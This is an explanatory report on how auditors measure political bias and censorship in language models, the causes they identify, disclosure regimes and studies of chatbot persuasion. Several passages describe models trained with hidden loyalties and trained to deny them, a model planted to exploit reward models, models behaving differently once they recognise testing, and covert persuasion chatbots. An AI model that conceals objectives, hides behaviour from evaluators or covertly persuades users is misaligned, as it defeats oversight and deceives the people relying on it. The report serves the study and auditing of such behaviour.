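An auditor needs a standard to judge whether an answer is biased. Anthropic, which publishes its own test for political bias, acknowledges that people don't agree on how to define or measure it. Auditors mostly use one of four standards: whether the facts are right, whether the model treats opposing requests equally, how close the answer is to public or expert opinion, and how much it differs from other models' answers.

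### One answer, four verdicts

In this example, whose details are all invented, someone asks a model, "Should our country admit more immigrants?", and it replies, "Yes, because immigration makes the economy larger." The claim about the economy is true, and other leading models give the same reply. Most voters want less immigration, while most economists want more. When asked for an essay on each side, the model writes a persuasive case for more immigration and a short, heavily qualified case for less.

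| Standard | What the auditor compares | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | The answer's factual claims with the evidence | Passes |
| Equal treatment | The two essays with each other | Fails |
| Closeness to opinion | The answer with survey results | Fails against voters, passes against economists |
| Difference from other models | The answer with the other models' answers | Passes |

Accuracy is the least disputed standard, but it can't settle disputes about values or detect one-sided omissions.

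Equal treatment works well for disputes about values but badly for questions the evidence has settled, such as whether soldiers shot civilians in Beijing in 1989.

A measure of bias based on opinion depends on whose opinions it uses. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors that measured bias by whether people perceived a slant. Users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning, and a small change to the prompt made many models seem more neutral. This measure is useful to a company that wants its users' trust, but users may see a slant in an accurate answer that they dislike.

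Bias can also be measured against party positions. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study from Sweden's 2026 election campaign. Researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 issues and compared their stances with those of the parties. The models favoured no single party and usually landed near the middle, except Grok, which deviated on migration, crime and gender. But the political middle differs between countries such as Sweden and the United States. In a country with censorship, the state has also helped form the opinions that a survey would measure.

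### Measuring distance from other models

The fourth standard doesn't require anyone to define a neutral answer. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) turned it into a statistical test. The auditor picks a target model, a subject it may be slanted on, and a group of peer models from other companies. GPT-4o writes the questions, and every model answers all of them.

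The first version of the test uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar content get similar lists. The distance between two answers is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, so it is 0 when the lists point in the same direction. With *K* models in total, the target's deviation on question *i* is its average distance from the other *K* − 1 answers:

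δᵢ = (sum of the distances from the target's answer to each peer's answer) / (*K* − 1)

The target's overall score is the average of δᵢ across all questions. A Welch *t*-test compares this score with the peers' average score, allowing for how much the scores vary from question to question. The difference counts as significant when a difference at least that large would arise less than 5 per cent of the time if the target were no more unusual than its peers.

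Embeddings show that an answer is different but not in what way. In the second version, an LLM judge therefore scores each answer from 1, for a neutral and factual reply, to 10, for complete censorship. If *s*ᵢ is the target's score on question *i*, its deviation is:

*d*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ − (median of the peers' scores on question *i*)

The overall result, *D*, is the median of all the *d*ᵢ. Arbabi and Kerschbaum use medians because the steps on such a scale are not equal. Going from 2 to 3 may be a smaller change than going from 8 to 9.

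This invented example has five questions, and higher scores mean more evasive answers. The auditor compares the same answers from the target with two different groups of peers.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Median deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's score | 6 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 6 | |
| Median of peer group A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | |
| Deviation from group A | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | **4** |
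| Median of peer group B | 6 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 5 | |
| Deviation from group B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **0** |

Comparing a model with its peers can't detect a bias they all share. A model that looks evasive beside one group of models can look ordinary beside another group that is just as evasive. For example, an auditor who compared a Chinese model only with other Chinese models might find nothing unusual in its answers about Tiananmen Square.

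A median can also hide restrictions that affect fewer than half of the questions. A target that refused 40 questions out of 100 and otherwise matched its peers would score 0.

To check that a result doesn't depend on a few unusual questions, a program draws a new set at random from the original questions, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the target and its peers. It does this 20,000 times, a procedure called bootstrapping. The difference is significant if it is above zero in nearly all the repetitions.

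### What the comparison found

Arbabi and Kerschbaum compared eight systems, counting DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's own service and on Amazon's cloud as two. The eight also included Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and the Meta AI chatbot, which Meta builds on Llama 4. The judge in this table is GPT-5.2.

| Subject | System | Average distance (system / peers) | Judge's deviation, compared with peers | Significant? |
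|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 100 questions | DeepSeek-R1, own service | 0.056 / 0.023 | 6 | Yes |
| China, 100 questions | DeepSeek-R1, on Amazon | 0.029 / 0.032 | −0.5 | No |
| United States, 100 questions | DeepSeek-R1, own service | 0.030 / 0.028 | 0 | No |
| Meta, 50 questions | Meta AI chatbot | 0.052 / 0.027 | 2.75 | Yes |
| Meta, 50 questions | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.030 / 0.034 | 0 | No |

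The American questions were a control, because if DeepSeek-R1 just had an unusual writing style, it should have stood out on those too. The Meta result shows that the method can also detect a company's caution about its own reputation, which is unrelated to state influence.

Both pairs of systems behaved differently depending on who ran them, so an audit has to name the service as well as the model. The result for Amazon's copy seems to conflict with the earlier evidence that R1's weights contain political restrictions, but a test based on averages and medians could have missed a milder slant or one that affected only some questions.

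The embedding test also produced false alarms. It flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Meta AI chatbot on the American questions, but the judges found nothing wrong with their answers, which probably differed only in style. Arbabi and Kerschbaum therefore recommend using embeddings as a cheap first screen and a judge to confirm the results.

They also tested the method on a bias of known strength by training copies of a small Llama model on mixtures of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude, with R1 supplying between 25 and 100 per cent. Copies trained on more of R1's answers deviated further. This confirms that the scores respond to R1's kind of evasiveness, but not that they would respond equally well to subtle framing.

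The judge generally gives propaganda an 8 and refusals a 9 or 10, where lower is better. This is a weakness in the scale, because a model that stopped refusing and started repeating the government's account, as successive versions of Qwen appear to have done, could get a better score.

GPT-4o also wrote the questions to provoke censorship or bias. The results show that DeepSeek's service deviates strongly on such questions, but they don't measure how often an ordinary user would notice the deviation.

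### Asking for both sides

A paired test makes the same request twice, changing one political detail. Liu and colleagues changed the place, for example from a Canadian city to a Chinese one. Anthropic changes the political side, so one prompt might ask the model to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other to argue for the Republicans'. The auditor compares the two answers with each other, so doesn't have to write an ideal answer.

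The auditor still has to decide which requests are true opposites, and that choice can affect the result. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) applied Anthropic's grading instructions to 12,318 pairs of texts from 11 models, covering 14 topics in 16 languages. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rated the model as equally helpful to both sides in 85.5 per cent of the pairs.

When the help was unequal, the model favoured the supporting side 11.5 times as often as the opposing side. The models were least even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change, where they treated both sides equally in 60 to 75 per cent of pairs. On each of the other eleven topics, the figure was above 82 per cent.

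The pattern is consistent, but some of it may come from the pairs themselves. "Supporting" meant supporting policies on issues such as gender equality and access to healthcare, and the case against them may be harder to make well. The judge could grade a pair as equal or as favouring one side, but could not record that one side's evidence was weaker.

### Removing the politics from a refused request

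A refusal is hard to interpret when a request is both political and potentially harmful. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* tried to separate these two possible reasons for refusing in November 2025. Half of its 3,600 prompts were based on tweets that X had removed or withheld, and half on subjects sensitive in China, adapted to several countries. GPT-4o extracted each prompt's topics and put them into the harmless template "Can you answer questions about …?"

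If *R* is the refusal rate for the original prompts and *C* the rate for the harmless versions, the share of refusals that disappears is 1 − *C*/*R*.

| Model | Original prompts refused | Harmless versions refused | Share that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% | 97% |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% | 81% |
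| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% | 66% |
| Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 25.8% | 11.8% | 54% |

The study contains two incompatible interpretations of these numbers. Its main definition counts a refusal of the harmless version as censorship, which makes the DeepSeek-trained model the worst in the table. But its introduction treats a drop in refusals when the political content is removed as the sign of censorship, which would make Llama 3.3 70B the worst.

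Both readings are uncertain, because the template changes the task as well as the political content. A model can reply "Yes, what would you like to know?" and then refuse the actual question. A seventh model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 87 per cent of the harmless versions, so its refusal rate of 27 per cent is based on the small share that remained.

In a second experiment, the researchers kept the original prompts but erased the information that marks a prompt as political from the internal representations of two small models. Refusals fell from 63 to 15 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 21 to 9 per cent in OLMo. This is better evidence that politics itself triggers refusals, since the prompts still contain the potentially harmful request. But auditors can do this only on models with open weights, and the erasure can damage a model in other ways. LlamaGuard 3,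 a model that screens prompts for safety, stopped working.

### Questionnaires and wording

Many tests of political bias give models a questionnaire such as the Political Compass, which asks people to agree or disagree with statements and places them on a political map. The answers are easy to score, but few users ask a chatbot to pick "agree" or "disagree". A model may choose a moderate option and still write a one-sided essay. Amayuelas and colleagues cite research in which rewording the prompt often changed the results of such tests, and they note that the Political Compass has a Western framing. A left–right score also can't show whether a model repeats Beijing's account of Xinjiang.

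Open-ended questions are also sensitive to wording. Amayuelas and colleagues had each model write texts that supported a position, opposed it or stayed neutral, then measured where the neutral texts fell between the other two groups. Replacing one neutral expression with another, such as "about" with "regarding", moved the neutral texts almost twice as far as changing the model. Changing the language moved them more than three times as far as changing the model, but the researchers used only one translation of each phrase, so the translations may account for some of that effect.

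Auditors who use only one wording per topic can mistake an effect of phrasing for a difference between companies. Repeating the same prompt doesn't solve this, so they need to ask each question in several ways and report how much the answers vary.

Most auditors also use a fresh account or a developer interface, while real users have a chat history. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a Princeton University audit of ChatGPT with 160 participants in five US states just before the November midterms. Participants asked ChatGPT the same election questions in their own accounts, twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges from different companies rated the slant of each answer from −3, favouring the Democrats, to +3, favouring the Republicans. Tameez (2026), in a Nieman Lab summary with the same title, reports that the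 judges found an outright endorsement in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Answers with memory on differed significantly in structure from those with memory off, which a test with fresh accounts would have missed.

### When the judge is also a model

LLM judges can grade thousands of answers, but the amount of bias they find can depend on which judge is used. Amayuelas and colleagues gave three judges the same 2,419 pairs. Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9 per cent of them even-handed, while GPT-5.4-mini rated 97.2 per cent that way. A company that used GPT-5.4-mini instead of Gemini 3 Flash could report about a fifth as much bias without changing its own model.

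The researchers examined 12 of the disagreements by hand and agreed with Gemini in 11. In some cases a model had listed the arguments it was asked for and then rebutted each one. GPT-5.4-mini passed these answers because they contained plenty of text. But the researchers had no independent human raters for this part of the study.

The third judge, Cohere's Command A, rated its own answers 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other judges did. It also seemed to apply the refusal scale backwards. The other two judges showed almost no preference for their own answers, so researchers should test for self-preference rather than assume it.

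Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a similar disagreement between two judges, GPT-5 and Claude. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one said only that the issue was complex and that people had different views, while Claude failed such pairs. The judges differed most over Llama 4, so its poor score depends partly on which judge graded it.

Agreement between two AI judges is only limited evidence that they are right, because both can overlook the same things. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 per cent of pairs, compared with 85 per cent for human graders in a similar exercise. In Yang and colleagues' study, however, both judges overlooked much of the official framing.

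Counting refusals takes less judgement than assessing how an answer is framed, so different judges are more likely to agree. But a count doesn't capture framing, which *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* leaves out by design.

### How companies test their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests of political bias, but they define success differently. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason.

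| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500, with 100 topics each asked from five political angles | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics |
| Success | A score near 0 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Similar depth, engagement and evidence for both sides |
| Main judge | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Models tested | Four of OpenAI's own | Two of its own and four competitors |
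| Published for outsiders | Sample prompts and simplified grading instructions | The full set of prompts and grading instructions |

OpenAI reported bias scores about 30 per cent lower for GPT-5 than for its earlier models, the worst of which scored 0.138. The models did well on neutral questions and worse on emotionally charged ones, especially liberal ones. OpenAI set no pass mark, and even its own reference answers scored above zero. The judge applies OpenAI's rules for objectivity, so a low score means a model follows those rules, which other people may not consider neutral.

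OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If 1 per cent of them were political, for example, 0.01 per cent of all responses would equal 1 per cent of the political ones. OpenAI did not publish the rate for political responses alone.

In Anthropic's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini did not, and Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the results.

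Anthropic still reports on political even-handedness in the system cards for its new models. Its June 2026 card and its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 each have a section on it.

The study by Amayuelas and colleagues comes closest to an independent repetition. It used Anthropic's grading instructions with different prompts and a different judge, and gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a score of 81 per cent and GPT-5.4-mini a score of 84. The models, topics and languages also differed, so these results don't contradict the companies' figures, but they show that a company's models don't score in the nineties on every such test. OpenAI's test is harder to repeat because a few sample prompts are not enough to reconstruct it.

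Both companies published their results while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI". Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) notes that companies did not yet know how to comply with the 2025 order on federal purchasing, and Fortune described Anthropic's test in the same political context. The campaign gave both companies a reason to focus on the divide between American liberals and conservatives, though that doesn't make their results false.

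### Why a good score on American issues says little about foreign governments

OpenAI took its topics from the platforms of the main US parties and from American cultural disputes. Anthropic acknowledges that it focused on US politics and did not assess its models' performance in other countries. Neither company's main test would therefore have revealed the uneven treatment of foreign leaders that the Oversight Board found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Euronews' *AI more critical of Western leaders than autocrats, study finds* (2026) reports another difference that comparing Democrats with Republicans would not reveal.

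OpenAI says early results suggest that the main kinds of bias are the same across regions. If so, its five categories are useful in other regions, but the amount of bias could still differ. OpenAI also left web search out of its test, so the scores don't measure how state media affects the sources an AI search tool retrieves.

A better test would repeat the same request while changing the government, the leader and the language. It would also have to judge answers to factual questions differently from responses to requests for help with a task. If a user asks whether journalists go to prison for criticising the government, an accurate answer about China should differ from one about Norway. If a user asks for a flyer for a peaceful protest, the model has much less reason to treat the two governments differently, unless the flyer could put the user in danger.

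## Can an audit show who or what caused a bias?

In March 2026 the Oversight Board prompted Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open-weight model, five times for a protest flyer against Xi Jinping and got a refusal each time. One refusal included a warning that such material could be "sensitive or illegal in certain jurisdictions, including China", although the request came from Australia and Meta is an American company.

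An auditor can count such refusals without much trouble. Explaining them is harder, because several causes can produce the same reply.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would separate it from the others | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or slanted training data | The model already lacks the facts, or repeats the slant, before post-training | Weights from before post-training, ideally the data too |
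| Post-training | The earlier version answers and the later one refuses | Both sets of weights |
| Hidden instruction | The refusal disappears when the same model runs with a different system prompt | Control of the system prompt, or a published copy |
| Filter | The model writes an answer that never reaches the user | The provider's logs, or the same weights on another service |
| Retrieval | The answer changes when the tool receives different pages | Control over search, or a record of the pages fetched |
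| Legal order | A written demand that predates the change | Company or government records |
| A company's guess about what officials want | Staff discuss officials' likely reaction, but no demand exists | Internal messages, interviews |

A legal order or a guess about what officials want can affect a tool's answers only through a mechanism such as post-training or a filter. An auditor can therefore correctly identify the mechanism that caused a refusal without knowing who wanted the tool to refuse.

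Llama's refusals probably came from the model's weights, because the Oversight Board's test bypassed the companies' own system prompts, filters and web search. The Board lists three possible causes: biases in the training data, the interaction of several alignment methods, and deliberate restrictions. It acknowledges that it can't tell which of them contributed.

### Outputs alone

An auditor who sees only a tool's answers can still narrow down the cause of a bias by changing one condition at a time. If the tool lets users switch off web search and it still refuses a question without it, the retrieved pages did not cause that refusal. When two companies host the same model weights and the answers differ, this suggests that the service caused the difference. This happened with DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's own servers and on Amazon's. Outsiders can also compare when Grok's political answers changed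 with when its published instructions changed.

Comparing models from different countries is much less informative about causes, because their developers differ in more than regulation. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the requests they sent to a single model. That shows what triggers a refusal, such as a Chinese city name, but not how it became a trigger.

Refusals are also harder to observe than older forms of censorship. Researchers can find and count deleted social media posts, but only the user who receives a refusal sees it. Auditors have to invent their own questions, and they would need the provider's logs to learn how often real users get the same response.

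### Open weights

An auditor who downloads a model can test its weights without the original provider's hidden instructions and filters. They can compare versions from before and after post-training, or alter the model's internal activity and see whether the answer changes, as Frank did.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used open weights to test whether Chinese models lack facts or suppress them. They put 90 questions to two Qwen3 models about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. The models often gave false answers but occasionally correct ones, so their training almost certainly included some of the facts.

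Occasional correct answers don't prove that a model is suppressing facts, though. A model trained on a hundred official accounts for every accurate one might also repeat the official version most of the time and the accurate version now and then, without any political post-training. But such training data would not so easily explain why the models, when asked to judge their own answers, identified the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model could. This is good evidence of suppression, at least on the questions tested. The researchers picked those questions from a pool of 960 because Qwen3 answered them especially badly, so the results don't show how often the model suppresses facts in general.

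A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers gave false answers much less often than R1 did, possibly because Llama's original training was uncensored. A restriction can therefore weaken when one model is trained on another's answers, which makes it harder to trace a bias to its source.

A model's weights are numbers that contain no record of which document, employee or order influenced them. They also don't contain the keyword lists and test questions that Chinese companies submit to the regulator. Training spreads the effect of each example across a very large number of weights, and quite different collections of examples can produce similar behaviour. A learned refusal to discuss June 1989 might come from examples written for China's safety tests, from an overcautious employee, or from answers copied from another company's model, and the weights could look much the same in each case.

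Even a measurement of a model's internals needs a comparison. The politics audit in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compares one model with a panel of reference models, and the researchers warn against treating the finding as a judgment of the model itself. They also withhold their prompts, partly because publishing them could endanger collaborators with ties to the countries concerned. Other researchers can request the material, but casual readers can't check the result.

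### Full access to data and records

An auditor who has the training data can search for the examples that taught the model to refuse, then train a copy without them. Waight and colleagues did the reverse by adding scripted Chinese news to Llama 2's training data. Retraining a large commercial model for each suspected cause would be very expensive, so an auditor would probably have to use smaller copies, which may behave differently.

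Company records matter more than data for finding out who was responsible. Useful records include the instructions given to people who rate answers, the dated history of every filter and system prompt, correspondence with governments, and messages among staff. If a ministry complains on Monday and an engineer adds a filter on Tuesday, citing the complaint, that is strong evidence of state influence. If there was no complaint and the engineer writes that the company should avoid upsetting the ministry before a product launch, the company was guessing at what the ministry would object to.

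Some cases would stay unresolved even then, because an official can make a request in conversation and an employee can act on it without writing anything down.

Causes can also overlap. Take an invented model that refuses 90 out of 100 political questions:

| What the auditor removes | Refusals that remain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 |
| The hidden instruction | 85 |
| The political post-training | 80 |
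| Both | 5 |

If the auditor tested each cause separately, they would attribute 5 refusals to the instruction and 10 to the post-training, and might decide that neither matters much. Together the two causes account for 85 refusals, because either one is usually enough to produce a refusal. There is no single correct way to divide those 85 between them.

### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can test auditing methods by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective, using a mixture of internal analysis, data searches and revealing prompts. The fourth team could only query the model, and failed.

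The result fits the idea that access matters, but one team's failure is weak evidence. Its members may have been less skilled or less lucky. The successful teams also had both weights and data, so the exercise doesn't show which of the two an auditor needs more.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked. An automated auditor, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if an LLM judge found that at least one guess was right.

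| Tools available to the automated auditor | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many unfinished texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus results from a general-purpose automated audit | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a change to the target's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

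Tools that work on a model's internals did worse overall than the best tools that use only its outputs. This doesn't contradict the 2025 exercise, because the automated auditor never had the training data. It also often failed to make good use of a tool's results, a problem that human experts might avoid. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that tests of outputs largely missed a planted loyalty to a politician, while checks of the training data found the planted examples.

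How far these results apply to political bias depends heavily on how the model was trained. In AuditBench, the automated auditor had more trouble with models trained on example conversations than with models trained on documents describing the behaviour. Under China's standard, staff write example answers, which is closer to the harder case. But many political restrictions are not secret, and an auditor needs only one question to find a flat refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square. The results are more relevant to subtle framing or a loyalty that appears only in certain situations.

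All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the auditor would wrongly report one in a model that had none. The most successful method also needs the model to continue raw text, which providers of closed chatbots often don't allow. Even a correct guess only describes what the model does, because the auditor didn't have to name the person who had ordered the behaviour.

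### Why findings expire

The Oversight Board limits its results to the model versions it tested in March 2026 and warns that later versions may behave differently. It was able to list those versions by their technical names, but people who use a chatbot in an app may see only a product name, and the provider may change the weights, the system prompt or a filter without announcing it.

Changes in search results can also change an AI search tool's answers. If a government publishes a press release overnight, the tool can give a new answer the next morning even though nobody has changed the model. Someone who repeats an audit three months later and finds half as many refusals therefore can't assume that the company fixed the problem.

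An auditor can partly solve this by saving the pages that the tool retrieved and giving them, with the same questions, to a downloaded model whose weights can't change. If the downloaded model scores as it did before, the judge and the scoring probably haven't changed, so the change in the commercial tool's score came from the service itself or from the web. If the downloaded model's score has changed too, the audit may be at fault.

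Location, language and account history also affect the answers. A refusal that an auditor gets in English from a new account in Sydney may not occur in Turkish for a long-standing user in Ankara. Auditors can't test every combination, so they have to report which ones they tried.

Models may also recognise that someone is testing them. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for safety, lists this among the main limits of testing only a finished model. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites the company's joint work with OpenAI, in which models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected their behaviour. That work was about models that might act against their developers, and it isn't evidence that models hide political bias. But forty questions in a row about Tibet, Taiwan and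 Tiananmen Square look like a test, and mixing them with ordinary requests is an easy precaution.

### What each kind of disclosure could reveal

**Logs of government requests** would be the most direct evidence of a legal order or formal complaint. The Oversight Board also wants companies to tell users when a legal restriction or government pressure has affected an answer, and to name the country. Meta set a precedent in 2024, when it began telling users when it had removed a post because of a government request. A complete log would also help by ruling out requests. If a model refused to criticise the Thai king and the log showed no contact from Thailand, the auditor could concentrate on training data and the company's own caution. However, companies would probably never log informal hints, and some governments forbid them to disclose demands.

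**Published system prompts** can help outsiders find a hidden instruction or rule one out, as Simon Willison did for Grok's searches of Elon Musk's posts. They are evidence of cause only if the company publishes every version with its date. They also won't include the prompts written by other businesses that build products on the company's model.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, including the main web domains they collected from. A summary could show that a developer had copied a state news agency's website. It would miss most state text like the text Waight and colleagues found, because little of that was on known government or news sites. A list of domains also can't show which answers the developer rewarded in post-training.

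**Access under the EU's Digital Services Act.** The Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on very large online platforms and search engines. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, and OpenAI had until the end of November to comply. The Commission had designated Google Search and Microsoft's Bing in 2023, so the DSA arguably already covered their AI features.

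*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that ChatGPT's search function is now subject to requirements for risk assessments, independent audits, data access and transparency reporting. Vetted researchers can request data to study risks to elections, public debate and freedom of expression. They might ask which pages ChatGPT retrieved for a set of political questions, or how often a filter blocked an answer. That would help them distinguish bias caused by retrieval or filtering from bias caused by the model's training.

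It is less clear whether they could obtain training data or rater instructions. The designation is based on ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU, who are only some of its users there. The new duties may not cover answers that ChatGPT writes without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the Commission's supervision to settle many such questions over the coming months.

### May the embedded assessors look at political bias?

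Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed in late 2026 to let outside assessors work inside the company. These people could in principle see much of the evidence that other auditors lack. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task. It includes training data, versions of a model saved during training, source code, and discussions with the researchers responsible. Their announced subjects, however, are about safety:

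| Assessor | Company | Announced subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| METR | OpenAI | Unwanted behaviour in one large training run, and the systems that monitor models |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models undermine their developers' controls |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring and correcting training by studying model internals |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar faults |

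None of these subjects is political bias or government requests. The closest is manipulation, which Transluce will review during a six-week pilot from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff may run some of their own tests on the models available to them, which could conceivably include a political one. But OpenAI decides whether to grant further access, can request redactions, and does not allow Transluce to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the programme as a first phase, so the subjects could widen later.

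The restrictions would matter a good deal in a search for state influence. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. A company's guesses about what officials want would probably appear in those messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

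Anthropic's terms are more generous. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, but it can require redactions in certain categories. These include customer data and confidential communications with lawyers, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). A company that receives a government order will normally consult its lawyers, so Anthropic could require METR to redact some of the best evidence about such an order.

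METR's first report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. It states that the assessors could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. A House of Commons committee then asked about the redactions. On 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the missing material and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

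## Is open state alignment morally worse than undisclosed commercial steering?

An audit that can't show who caused a slant also doesn't settle how much harm the slant does, or whether a government that openly prescribes answers is more to blame than a company that quietly steers them. That depends partly on whether slanted answers change what people believe.

### Do slanted answers change minds?

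*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked to language models instructed to argue for one side of a political issue. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Four leading models moved opinions by 8.6 to 11.8 points on a 100-point scale. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in one of the experiments still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect. The models persuaded best when told to supply facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

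Opinions about presidential candidates moved less. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports on an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans in 2024. Kamala Harris supporters moved almost 4 points out of 100 towards Donald Trump after talking to a pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking to a pro-Harris one. About a third of the effect remained after a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study.

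Participants in that study knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion. They built a working chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an unmodified chatbot over the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

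The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If basic income had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by about 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by about 1 point, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

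One reason is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never saw the subject mentioned. The users who did see it still changed their views much less than those who had the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained argument.

An AI search tool doesn't have to wait for an opening, because the user supplies the topic. Two other experiments come closer to that situation:

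- Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about debated health issues. An AI summary that stressed benefits or harms moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation towards its own stance. It had more effect at the top of the page than in the middle.
- Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, gave 1,912 Americans summaries of a 1919 strike and of student protests in 1968. People who read GPT-4o's summaries gave answers on related issues that were 0.14 standard deviations more liberal than those of people who read Wikipedia's. GPT-4o's summaries were factually accurate, and nobody had asked it for a slant.

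The second result shows that framing alone can matter, but it compares two texts and doesn't prove that Wikipedia's was the neutral one.

All these settings differ from ordinary search. The researchers chose the topics, and most participants had no practical reason to want an answer. A real user may read one sentence and leave, or open the links and compare accounts. Political questions are also a small part of what people ask. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 6 per cent touched on politics or social issues more broadly.

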